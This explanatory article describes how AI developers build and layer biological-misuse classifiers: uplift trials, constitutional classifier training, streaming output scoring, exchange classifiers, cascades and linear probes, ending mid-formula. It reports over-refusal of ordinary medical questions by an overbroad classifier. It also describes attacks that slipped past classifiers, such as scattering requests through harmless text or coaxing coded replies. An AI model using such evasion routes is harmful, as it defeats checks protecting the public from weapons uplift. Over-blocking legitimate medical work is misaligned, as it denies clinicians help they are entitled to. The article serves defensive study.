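# Biological misuse classifiers for frontier AI models, and access to the versions without them

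## What the classifiers guard against, and what "unfiltered" means

A biological misuse classifier is an AI system that works alongside a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and scores text for signs that someone wants help with a biological weapon. It can be a separate model or a small detector attached to the main one. A blocking classifier uses its score to stop the request or reply immediately, while other classifiers only keep a record for later review. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, both run blocking classifiers around their strongest models.

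Developers also let some employees, contractors and outside testers, and sometimes scientists, use the same models with the classifiers off. How much this matters depends on what the classifiers block and what protection a model still has without them.

The classifiers guard against uplift, which is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using a model, compared with doing without it. Uplift is close to zero when a model repeats what a search engine would have found in ten minutes, however alarming the text looks. But it may be large if the model finds a mistake that would have ruined a month of laboratory work, even if every sentence of the answer is in a textbook. Biology is hard to police because so much of it is dual-use, meaning legitimate work whose methods or results could also be used for a weapon.

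### Two kinds of attacker

Developers plan for two threats: people with little expertise might recreate known biological threats, and highly skilled people might get help making weapons. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes both. Anthropic has set a capability threshold for each, a level of model ability that calls for stronger protections. The current wording is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since 8 July.

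Anthropic calls the threshold for known weapons CB-1 in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential and then use it.

CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic imagines a very different attacker, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Such a team already has most of what it needs but lacks one of the world's few hundred or so top specialists, who could see the project through from design to release. A model reaches CB-2 if it can take that specialist's place for weapons whose consequences would match or exceed those of COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold in May, so older accounts of CB-2 describe something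 slightly different.

OpenAI's counterpart to CB-1 is the "High" level of biological capability in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its scheme for tracking dangerous abilities. OpenAI summarises this level as one where a model could give novices with some relevant training enough help to create a biological or chemical threat.

None of these definitions quantifies uplift. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them, and Anthropic's "significantly help" is just as vague. In practice OpenAI has leaned towards caution, classing its ChatGPT Agent system as High without definitive evidence of the risk. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), presents that choice as a model for the industry. It seems a reasonable way to handle a vague threshold, but it means that a "High"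 or "CB-1" label reflects a decision about precautions rather than a measurement of uplift.

Anthropic's plans for its classifiers also depend on the threshold. For CB-1, it plans classifiers at least as robust as its original ones, with exemptions for trusted users. For CB-2, it plans to extend protections of the same strength to a wider set of uses. The wider set will cover more ordinary research, so more scientists will have grounds to ask for an exemption.

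### What the uplift trials found

The best direct evidence on novices comes from a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models. Four in five participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, with safety training and a short course on using language models but no instruction in the biology. The five tasks simulated the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence but yielded a harmless product. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each had come from.

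The researchers had committed in advance to measuring how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few finishers, that difference is not evidence that the models helped or hindered. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

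After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that help from language models makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes a modest decrease, no effect, and more than a doubling.

This result is somewhat reassuring, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core tasks. Hardly anyone did, which left the trial with roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The model group was also ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and people who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells. The participants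 also had a laboratory and materials ready for them, which a real attacker would have to arrange. These models probably gave novices a modest benefit in the laboratory, and a very large one is unlikely.

The qualifier "these models" matters. Hong and colleagues began the trial with Google's Gemini 2.5 family, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 family. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the last weeks of the trial.

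A study limited to computer-based tasks points the other way. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biology problems. It was a project of the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, with university researchers. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47 with technical backgrounds did programming tasks, each under only one condition. The available models included o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4 was added halfway through.

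Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which most people would read as a larger change than it is; the increase in accuracy was closer to 3.5-fold. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with models averaged 0.277 out of 1, novices without them 0.051, and human experts 0.222. The comparison with experts probably favors the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The written results also come from only ten people, and some participants in the study had experience testing language models, which most novices do not. Still, these weaknesses are not enough to explain the gap between novices with and without models. Models produced no gain on only one benchmark, where everyone had received the key scientific paper, so there was less left for a model to find.

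The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Language models are good at answering hard questions about a procedure, and on most of the problem sets in Zhang and colleagues' study they scored higher alone than novices did when using them. Carrying out the procedure takes manual skill and observation, plus enough knowledge to notice a wrong answer. In the laboratory trial, the models often produced incorrect genetic sequences, which novices were poorly equipped to catch.

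Anthropic has run a trial that comes closer to the actual threat. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The same survey found no such trial at six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. Results from such small groups can justify a precaution but can't establish the size of the effect, and the trials tested written plans rather than the ability to carry them out.

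Developers make much stronger claims about newer models. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's definitions, records that the company judged Claude Mythos Preview likely to have crossed CB-1, because it gave specific information that saved even experts substantial time. In the June 2026 *Claude Fable 5* system card, which also covers Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic placed the model above CB-1 and below CB-2 but called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than before. It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 between CB-1 and CB-2. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, however, it described the uplift as limited for people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

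These are a company's judgements about its own products, and outsiders can only partly check them. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment from September 2026, agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2 but criticized the evidence. The conclusion relied on perhaps fewer than ten human experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and Anthropic had disclosed no third-party check of the chemical and biological findings.

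The trials may also have measured the wrong people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uplift to experts matters more for the worst outcomes than uplift to novices. If so, a null result among undergraduates is weak evidence about CB-2, where the attackers already know how to work in a laboratory and can tell a good answer from a bad one. This is a serious argument that neither trial answers, but novices still matter because there are so many more of them. Biological misuse is also not wholly hypothetical. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists it among the kinds of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

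### Four versions of one model

When Anthropic refers to a model without safeguards, or a newspaper refers to a model with its filters off, the phrase could mean several different things. Developers build an assistant in stages and can run the model at more than one of them.

A base model, in the strict sense, has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. People also use "base model" loosely for whatever model the classifiers surround, which causes a lot of confusion. A helpful-only model has been trained to follow instructions but has not been trained to refuse, and developers keep such versions for testing and research. A refusal-trained model has been trained both to assist and to decline harmful requests. The deployed system, which the public uses, is the refusal-trained model with classifiers around it.

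Answers to harmless questions can contain some of the vocabulary that a biological classifier has to screen for. For example, a good answer to "Why does the flu vaccine change every year?" explains how the virus mutates until existing immunity no longer recognises it.

| Version | The flu question | An open request for help with a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Continues the text, perhaps with an answer, perhaps with more quiz questions | Continues the text; neither refusal nor useful help is reliable |
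| Helpful-only model | Answers | Tries to answer |
| Refusal-trained model, classifiers off | Answers | Normally declines, but nothing outside the model stops a reply if the refusal fails |
| Deployed system | Answers, unless a classifier raises a false alarm and blocks a perfectly good reply | Normally declines, and a classifier can stop the exchange even if the refusal fails |

Removing the classifiers does not by itself remove the refusals. Refusal training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, whereas an operator can switch off a classifier without changing those weights, even when the classifier is a small detector attached to the main model. OpenAI lists the two as separate measures. It trains its models to refuse explicitly harmful requests and, on dual-use topics, to give general insight without the detail a novice would need. Separately, its filters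 block replies that look unsafe. A developer could also put a helpful-only model behind classifiers, which would still block whatever they detected.

"Unfiltered access" can mean use of a helpful-only model, or it can mean classifier-exempt access, in which the blocking classifiers are off but the refusal training stays. Published descriptions often don't specify which. Hong and colleagues state that their models ran without safety classifiers, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that blocking classifiers did not run, but neither statement shows whether the models still refused requests. The Future of Life Institute describes the Claude version in Anthropic's trial as having "safeguards removed", which sounds more like a helpful-only model but doesn't prove that it was one.

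The difference matters more the better refusal training works, and the evidence on that is unfavorable. In the computer-based study, 89.6% of participants with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current protections hardly hinder misuse in realistic conditions, but the figure does not support so strong a conclusion. It comes from an analysis of participants' written remarks, so it counts people who did not mention a problem. Most of the questions also looked far more like legitimate science than like a request for a weapon, so a model that answered them may have been doing what its developer intended.

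## How a biological misuse classifier is trained

A classifier learns from labelled examples, but no developer could easily collect thousands of real requests for help with a biological weapon. Anthropic therefore writes down rules and has a language model invent the examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method step by step, and Anthropic followed the same outline when it rebuilt the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. The paper leaves out some details for security reasons, and the full rules it prints are for chemical weapons. The same procedure works for biology, although the rules are probably harder to write.

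### From rules to examples

The rules are two lists in ordinary English, which together make up the "constitution" in the paper's title. One list describes content the classifier should block, and the other describes content it should allow. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, gives the example that a recipe for mustard is allowed but a recipe for mustard gas is not.

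A helpful-only model then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies to them. The developer needs this model before it can build the classifier, because a refusal-trained model would decline to write much of the material. Even helpful-only models occasionally refuse, so another model removes the refusals. Otherwise, the classifier might learn to treat a polite refusal as an example of weapons help.

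The researchers then disguise the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the standing instructions around them, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They also combine several of these changes. A harmful request keeps its label after these changes, which pushes the classifier to respond to meaning instead of particular words. Adding more kinds of disguise generally made the classifiers more robust.

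For an early prototype, Sharma and colleagues also had a helpful-only model read descriptions of known jailbreaks and invent new ones. They dropped this step for the later chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly harmless examples it produced were too similar to the forbidden categories and added noise to the training data. They warn that poor attack examples can make a classifier worse, and recommend checking that each invented jailbreak gets a harmful reply from a helpful-only model.

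The last kind of training data is harmless text. A contractor supplied some of it, in the form of ordinary queries, so that Anthropic did not have to use its customers' conversations. The rest is synthetic and follows the list of permitted content. The researchers trained classifiers with and without the synthetic text, keeping the contractor's queries in both cases, and found that including it improved robustness to attacks by over 40%.

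Harmless examples help a classifier catch harmful ones because a developer can tolerate only so many false alarms. If the classifier gives high scores to ordinary chemistry questions, the developer has to raise the score at which it blocks, and more attacks get through. A classifier trained on many harmless chemistry questions can block at a lower score.

The permitted list for chemical weapons has three parts: everyday chemistry, everyday topics that don't involve chemistry, and harmful topics unrelated to chemical weapons, such as counterfeiting money. The harmful topics teach the classifier not to flag other kinds of wrongdoing, which are left to other safeguards. Removing any of the three parts made the classifiers worse.

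### Training the input and output classifiers

Sharma and colleagues used these examples to train two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. (The same examples could also train a linear probe, which reads the main model's internal activations.) The input classifier looks for harmful requests and for attempts to make the model reply in code. A coded reply could look meaningless to a classifier that reads only the output. An exchange classifier, which judges the request and reply together, can also help catch such replies.

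Both classifiers are themselves language models that Anthropic fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrow task. For the chemical-weapons version, it started from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and used the resulting classifiers to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It chose Haiku's base model, the version without assistant training. Versions with assistant training did worse, probably because they had already learned a notion of harm that conflicted with the rules. For example, a model that has learned to treat all talk of explosives as dangerous has to unlearn that before it can apply a rule about chemical weapons only.

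The input classifier works much like an ordinary language model. Anthropic places the user's text inside a template that describes the task, and the classifier completes a final sentence stating whether the text is harmful. The output classifier has an extra component, a value head, that produces a score between 0 and 1 after every token (a word or fragment of a word). In the paper's tests, the sentence-completion design was more accurate for both inputs and outputs, but the researchers chose the value head for outputs because it made it simpler to check a reply while the user is already reading it.

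### Stopping a reply midway

A chatbot normally displays its reply as it generates it. A classifier that waited for the end would either delay the whole reply or deliver its verdict after the user had read everything. The output classifier therefore has to predict, from the part of a reply that exists so far, whether the complete reply will be harmful. Sharma and colleagues train it to minimise the following quantity:

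$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

- $\mathcal{L}$ is the total penalty for one training example. Lower is better.
- $t_{1:T}$ is the complete reply, a sequence of $T$ tokens, and $t_{1:T'}$ is the part of it up to token $T'$.
- $y$ is the label of the complete reply, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.
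- $p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})$ is the classifier's score after $T'$ tokens, its estimate of the probability that the complete reply is harmful.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for the gap between a score and a label. It equals $-\ln p$ for a harmful reply and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a harmless one. On a harmful reply, a score of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 costs about 2.30.
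- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the next-token-prediction loss, the penalty used in ordinary language-model training for predicting the next token badly. Here it acts as a regulariser, which discourages the classifier from fitting its examples too narrowly.
- $\lambda$ is a number that the developer chooses to set how much the next-token penalty counts.

The sum includes a term for every position in the reply, and each term compares the score at that position with the same label. So the first word of a harmful reply is labeled harmful, even if that word is "The". Since many harmless replies also begin with "The", the classifier does best by giving it a low score and raising the score as later words indicate that the reply is heading toward harmful content. The score can therefore rise before the dangerous detail appears.

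This example uses two invented replies, each shortened to six tokens. The first answers the earlier question about why the flu vaccine changes every year, and its third token is part of a phrase about the virus escaping immunity. The second begins with general background and then gives help with a weapon.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu answer: current score | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
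| Flu answer: highest so far | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Weapons reply: current score | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Weapons reply: highest so far | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

With a threshold of 0.80, the flu answer reaches the user in full and the weapons reply stops at the sixth token. A threshold of 0.50 would stop the weapons reply one token sooner. A threshold of 0.40 would also stop the flu answer, at its third token, although the finished answer would have scored only 0.04.

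That last case shows why the highest score matters more than the final one. Once the system has cut off a reply, a later low score can't bring it back. Training on current scores alone doesn't account for this, and would give the flu answer a penalty of just 0.04 at the sixth token. If training uses the highest score so far, the penalty there is 0.58, as it is at every other position after the spike. Training then strongly discourages brief false alarms.

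The drawback is that only the highest-scoring token then affects the update to the classifier, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues train on a blend of the two scores, $(1-\omega)$ times the current score plus $\omega$ times the highest so far. The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and rises steadily, reaching 1 when training is three-quarters done.

A classifier could still recognise a harmful reply too late. To check for this, the researchers took 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts. If the output classifier had blocked a reply, they cut it at the point where its score crossed the threshold. A language model then judged whether the remaining text was harmful, and found that it was in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts. This low rate is reassuring about the classifier, but the software around it can also fail. During a trial of the prototype, a programming error let testers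 receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, and one tester's report looked at first like a complete defeat of the system.

Sharma and colleagues used an automatic search to choose thresholds for the two classifiers. The search tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within limits, set beforehand, on false alarms, in which the system turns away an innocent user. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the false alarm rate could rise by at most 0.5% for longer conversations and could be at most 5% for single questions. On OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmless questions, it could rise by at most 5%.

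### Where the rules draw the line

The hardest decisions come even earlier, in the wording of the rules, because every synthetic example gets its label from them. If the rules put vaccine research on the wrong list, the helpful-only model will produce thousands of wrongly labelled conversations about vaccines, and the classifier will learn the mistake, which neither more data nor a bigger classifier will fix.

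Anthropic's rules on chemical weapons content rely partly on a treaty. Its published list of forbidden content covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering any "Schedule 1" chemical, as defined in an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and evading controls on the supply of these chemicals. The permitted list includes school laboratory exercises and even very basic or vague information about chemical weapons. The rules still need interpretation, but a list of named substances settles many cases.

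In biology, the name of the organism is much less useful for telling whether a request is harmful. Explaining why flu vaccines change is textbook material, while asking for help to make a virus more harmful before releasing it is weapons work. A vaccine designer who wants to know which mutations would let a virus escape a new vaccine is doing dual-use research, which falls between the two. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two more examples: making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. In such cases, the person's purpose separates good uses from bad ones, but the text often doesn't reveal that purpose and a capable attacker will lie about it.

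The short wording of two other published sets of rules leaves these borderline cases unsettled. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) prints the instructions for a classifier used in its evaluation. The classifier must answer yes if a conversation provides actionable guidance on modifying or acquiring a biological weapon, or if an academic framing still enables real harm. It must answer no if the biology is clearly for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or defence, and the conversation contains no guidance for an attack. The vaccine designer's question plausibly meets both descriptions, since its purpose is medical and its academic framing could still enable harm.

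*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that was trained from a constitution and whose weights anyone can download. Its list of harmful categories deals with biology in one line, which covers enhancing pathogens, producing toxins and bypassing biosafety. Read literally, that line would also cover some legitimate pharmaceutical work. A short rule can still work if the permitted list includes enough exceptions, but then the boundary between harmful and permitted requests depends mostly on those exceptions.

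In all of these cases, the people who build the classifier also write the rules. They may consult outsiders, as Anthropic did in 2026, but they decide the final wording.

### The Fable 5 revision

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology blocked, because it did not yet have a classifier that could separate the risky questions from the rest precisely enough. Waiting for one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In the meantime, Anthropic used a very broad classifier and sent most biology questions to a less capable model, a switch it calls a fallback. People could still use Fable 5 for everything else.

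An independent study, *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of what the broad line caught. It tested the model on eight sets of medical questions before the revision. In one set, of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 92.3% of the refused questions belonged to Step 1, the part on basic science, compared with 45.1% of the questions Fable 5 answered. In a second set, many refused questions looked like a patient's case but were about a mechanism, such as how the heart's electrical system works.

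The model also refused 1,115 of 1,122 requests to suggest a diagnosis for a patient with a rare disease. When Okonkwo and colleagues removed the opening that cast the model as a clinical decision system, 1,011 of those requests still failed. Nearly every case failed in a collection made up mostly of severe childhood metabolic disorders, but only about half failed in another collection, where nearly all the cases the model answered were adult autoimmune diseases. The paper attributes the results for each collection to the original wording, but the failures add up to exactly 1,011, so they seem to come from the reworded test. The model was also inconsistent across similar cases. Of three patients with Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder, it answered for two and refused the third.

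The researchers could see only the responses from Anthropic's servers, so they could not establish that the biology classifier caused these refusals, but it is the most likely explanation. All the rare-disease refusals in the original test were empty replies with a refusal code, whereas a model that declines on its own usually writes out its refusal. On a specialist exam, 39 of the 305 refusals contained substantial clinical reasoning before the block, as one would expect if an output classifier had stopped the reply midway.

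Anthropic announced the revised classifier on 7 August. Over several weeks, its staff had rewritten the constitution and spelled out the benign uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised constitution, and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it allowed more benign requests and would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

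Anthropic explains the change with a diagram that runs from clearly benign content to clearly harmful content. Dual-use content lies next to the harmful end, and Anthropic blocks both. The classifier also blocks a safety margin of very probably harmless requests beside the dual-use zone. The revision narrowed that margin but left the line around dual-use research roughly where it was. Fable 5 now helps with understanding symptoms, interpreting laboratory results, ordinary biology education and more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, Claude Opus 5, which leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

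According to the August announcement, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next model in September, applies the same figure more narrowly, to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The narrower description is probably safer to rely on, because research questions continued to go to the Opus models.

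Neither version of the figure shows that the classifier got better at telling safe requests from dangerous ones. A developer could cut alarms by 85% just by raising the threshold, but the classifier would then miss more attacks. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at subtle distinctions, which is plausible given its new rules and training data. But the August announcement does not report how many harmful requests the old and new classifiers missed on the same test, or what the test contained, and "generally" could cover a wide range of results.

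For the dual-use questions that remain blocked, Anthropic has started to assess the user instead of the text. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals a version of the model with safeguards meant for research and development. Anthropic set up access to Claude Mythos 5.1 through this programme in partnership with the US government, which gives the government some part in deciding who can use the model. The arrangement continues with the newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as the same underlying model. A virologist and a member of the public may therefore get different answers because their versions have different safeguards.

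### What other developers have made public

Anthropic's rules are difficult to compare with those of its competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) surveyed the safety frameworks of the forum's members, who develop the most advanced models. All the frameworks mentioned automated monitoring of inputs and outputs, which can be as simple as searching for keywords or giving a general-purpose model written instructions. Only some mentioned custom-trained classifiers. The forum also found that the frameworks did not specify which safeguards suit biological risks.

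The survey dates from July 2025 and covers high-level policy documents, so a company whose documents don't mention a custom classifier may well have one. The forum gives Anthropic as its example of training from explicit rules. It says such classifiers may screen for dangerous biological procedures, weaponisation and concerning dual-use research, but this list doesn't describe any one company's categories.

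According to OpenAI's *life science research special access program*, approved institutions can get more detailed answers in dual-use areas. OpenAI considers each applicant's biosafety and security controls and the intended use, and it admits that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work. It therefore seems to have much the same arrangement as Anthropic, with a cautious rule for the public and a looser one for people it has vetted. OpenAI does not specify in the programme's description where either rule begins.

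Anthropic has disclosed more about its method, but the August announcement omits the text of the biology rules, the names of the experts who commented on them, and the size and mix of the training data. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an exact account of what triggers the classifier would help people evade it. The case for withholding the broad categories is weaker. Anthropic published its chemical-weapons rules in full in 2025, and a biology list at the same level of generality would let outside scientists point out where the rules classify legitimate work as misuse.

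## How classifiers are layered around a model

A request to a deployed model goes through several safeguards, only some of which are classifiers. Anthropic and OpenAI describe different parts of this sequence, but their descriptions fit together well enough to trace one request from start to finish. The vaccine designer's question about escape mutations is a useful example because almost any of the safeguards could plausibly stop it.

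### One request from start to finish

The account comes first, because it determines which safeguards apply. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company exempts some organisations from certain classifier actions if it already has a relationship with them and has checked that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its usage policy. Anthropic continues to monitor these users and can turn the blocking back on. The vaccine designer has an ordinary account, so all the safeguards apply to her.

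The system then scores her question. A high enough score would end the exchange here, but suppose that hers falls just short.

Next, the model responds as it was trained to, and might decline or give a partial answer. For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe-completions, which trains the model to keep its reply safe instead of judging whether a request is acceptable by the user's apparent intent. A model trained this way could explain in general how viruses escape immunity but leave out the particular mutations. OpenAI reported that this worked better than the refusal training of its earlier model o3, especially on dual-use prompts.

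The classifiers keep scoring the reply as it appears. If the score crosses the threshold, OpenAI's system blocks the reply, while Anthropic reroutes biology requests from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5, so an honest user can still get an answer. Anthropic justifies this by saying that Opus 5 can't help a malicious user as much. But Anthropic has also placed Opus 5 above CB-1, so the safety of the fallback depends on Opus 5's own safeguards.

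At OpenAI, a blocked reply triggers an automated review, and people look at the exchange when necessary. Anthropic also runs slower, more powerful classifiers on stored conversations to find replies that its real-time classifiers missed, though only after those replies have gone out. When this turns up a successful attack, Anthropic has a language model write many variations on it and trains a classifier on them, aiming to fix the weakness within days or weeks. The company's research found that this works well against similar attacks and less well against different ones.

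Finding a harmful exchange a day late is still useful. The biosecurity experts Anthropic consulted thought that most of the ways a model could contribute to a weapon involve repeated help over a long period, so an attacker who gets one good answer and then loses the account may not have gained much.

Detecting misuse after the fact only works if the developer keeps the conversations, and some customers pay not to have theirs kept. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because some harmful projects look innocent when each request is viewed separately. The change would apply even to customers whose data Anthropic currently doesn't retain.

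The last step is enforcement, in which OpenAI can suspend an account, investigate its owner and, in egregious cases, notify the police. Real cases reach this stage. The news outlet WDBO reports that the misuse Anthropic described in September 2026 included a request for help making a virus more harmful.

### Why one classifier now reads both sides

The first generation of Anthropic's system used one classifier for the request and another for the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), describes the system that replaced it.

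The older design had two known weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material so that the input classifier didn't flag it. They could also get the model to reply in coded language, which the output classifier missed because it checked the reply without the request that explained the code.

Both attacks make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. A less capable model is less useful to someone making a weapon, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces capability less.

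An exchange classifier addresses both weaknesses. It scores the request alone, then scores the request and the reply so far together after each small batch of tokens. When the model starts to reassemble a scattered request, the pieces appear together in the reply, where the classifier can detect them. The researchers didn't need to train a new classifier, because their existing input classifier worked well when they gave it the whole exchange.

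Red-teamers found serious weaknesses in the exchange classifier less than half as often as in the other system when both were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The two systems guarded different Claude models, but the researchers argue this matters little because robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

The drawback was a 50% increase in computation. The older design used a very small model to read the replies, but the new one needed a model the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

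### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running an expensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. Anthropic's solution was a cascade: a cheap classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. The average cost per exchange is

$$\text{overhead} = c_1 + f \times c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the first classifier, $c_2$ is the cost of the second, and $f$ is the share of traffic that the first one escalates.

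Suppose the first classifier adds 1% to the cost of running the model, the second adds 20% when it runs, and the first escalates 5% of traffic to the second. The overhead is 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or 2%. Running only the second classifier, on all traffic, would add 20%. If the first classifier escalated half the traffic, the overhead would rise to 11%, which would halve the saving.

The first classifier can raise many false alarms because it sends flagged requests to a second check instead of refusing them. If it flags a biology student's homework, the student probably won't notice the extra check.

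The first classifier's misses are a bigger problem, because the second classifier only checks exchanges that the first one flags. If the first classifier catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches about 88%, which is lower than either rate. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal red-teaming data.

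In the first version of the cascade, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the expensive classifier's cost is set to 1, the formula gives a total of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43. The cheap classifier accounts for 77% of that total, matching the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

This version used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Using the newer, more efficient second-stage classifier alone would have cut compute threefold, and the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

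### What linear probes add

To make the first stage cheaper still, the researchers stopped using a separate model for it. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses. The model has to compute these anyway. A linear probe takes the activations at each token, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results:

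$$p_t = \sigma(z_t), \qquad z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b$$

- $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, taken from every layer of the model.
- $W$ is the list of learned weights and $b$ is a learned constant.
- $z_t$ is the raw score, called a logit. Positive values point towards harm.
- $\sigma$ is a function that converts the logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 3 becomes about 0.95.
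- $p_t$ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, judging from the text so far.

Running a probe takes almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's openly available Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. With a probe, $c_1$ is effectively zero.

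Training a probe raises the same difficulty as training the older output classifier: the label describes the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. The researchers made two changes to deal with this. During training, they averaged the logit over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not condemn a whole reply. The flu answer's brief jump to 0.44 in the earlier example would mostly disappear in such an average. They also gave some positions more weight than others in the training penalty:

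$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

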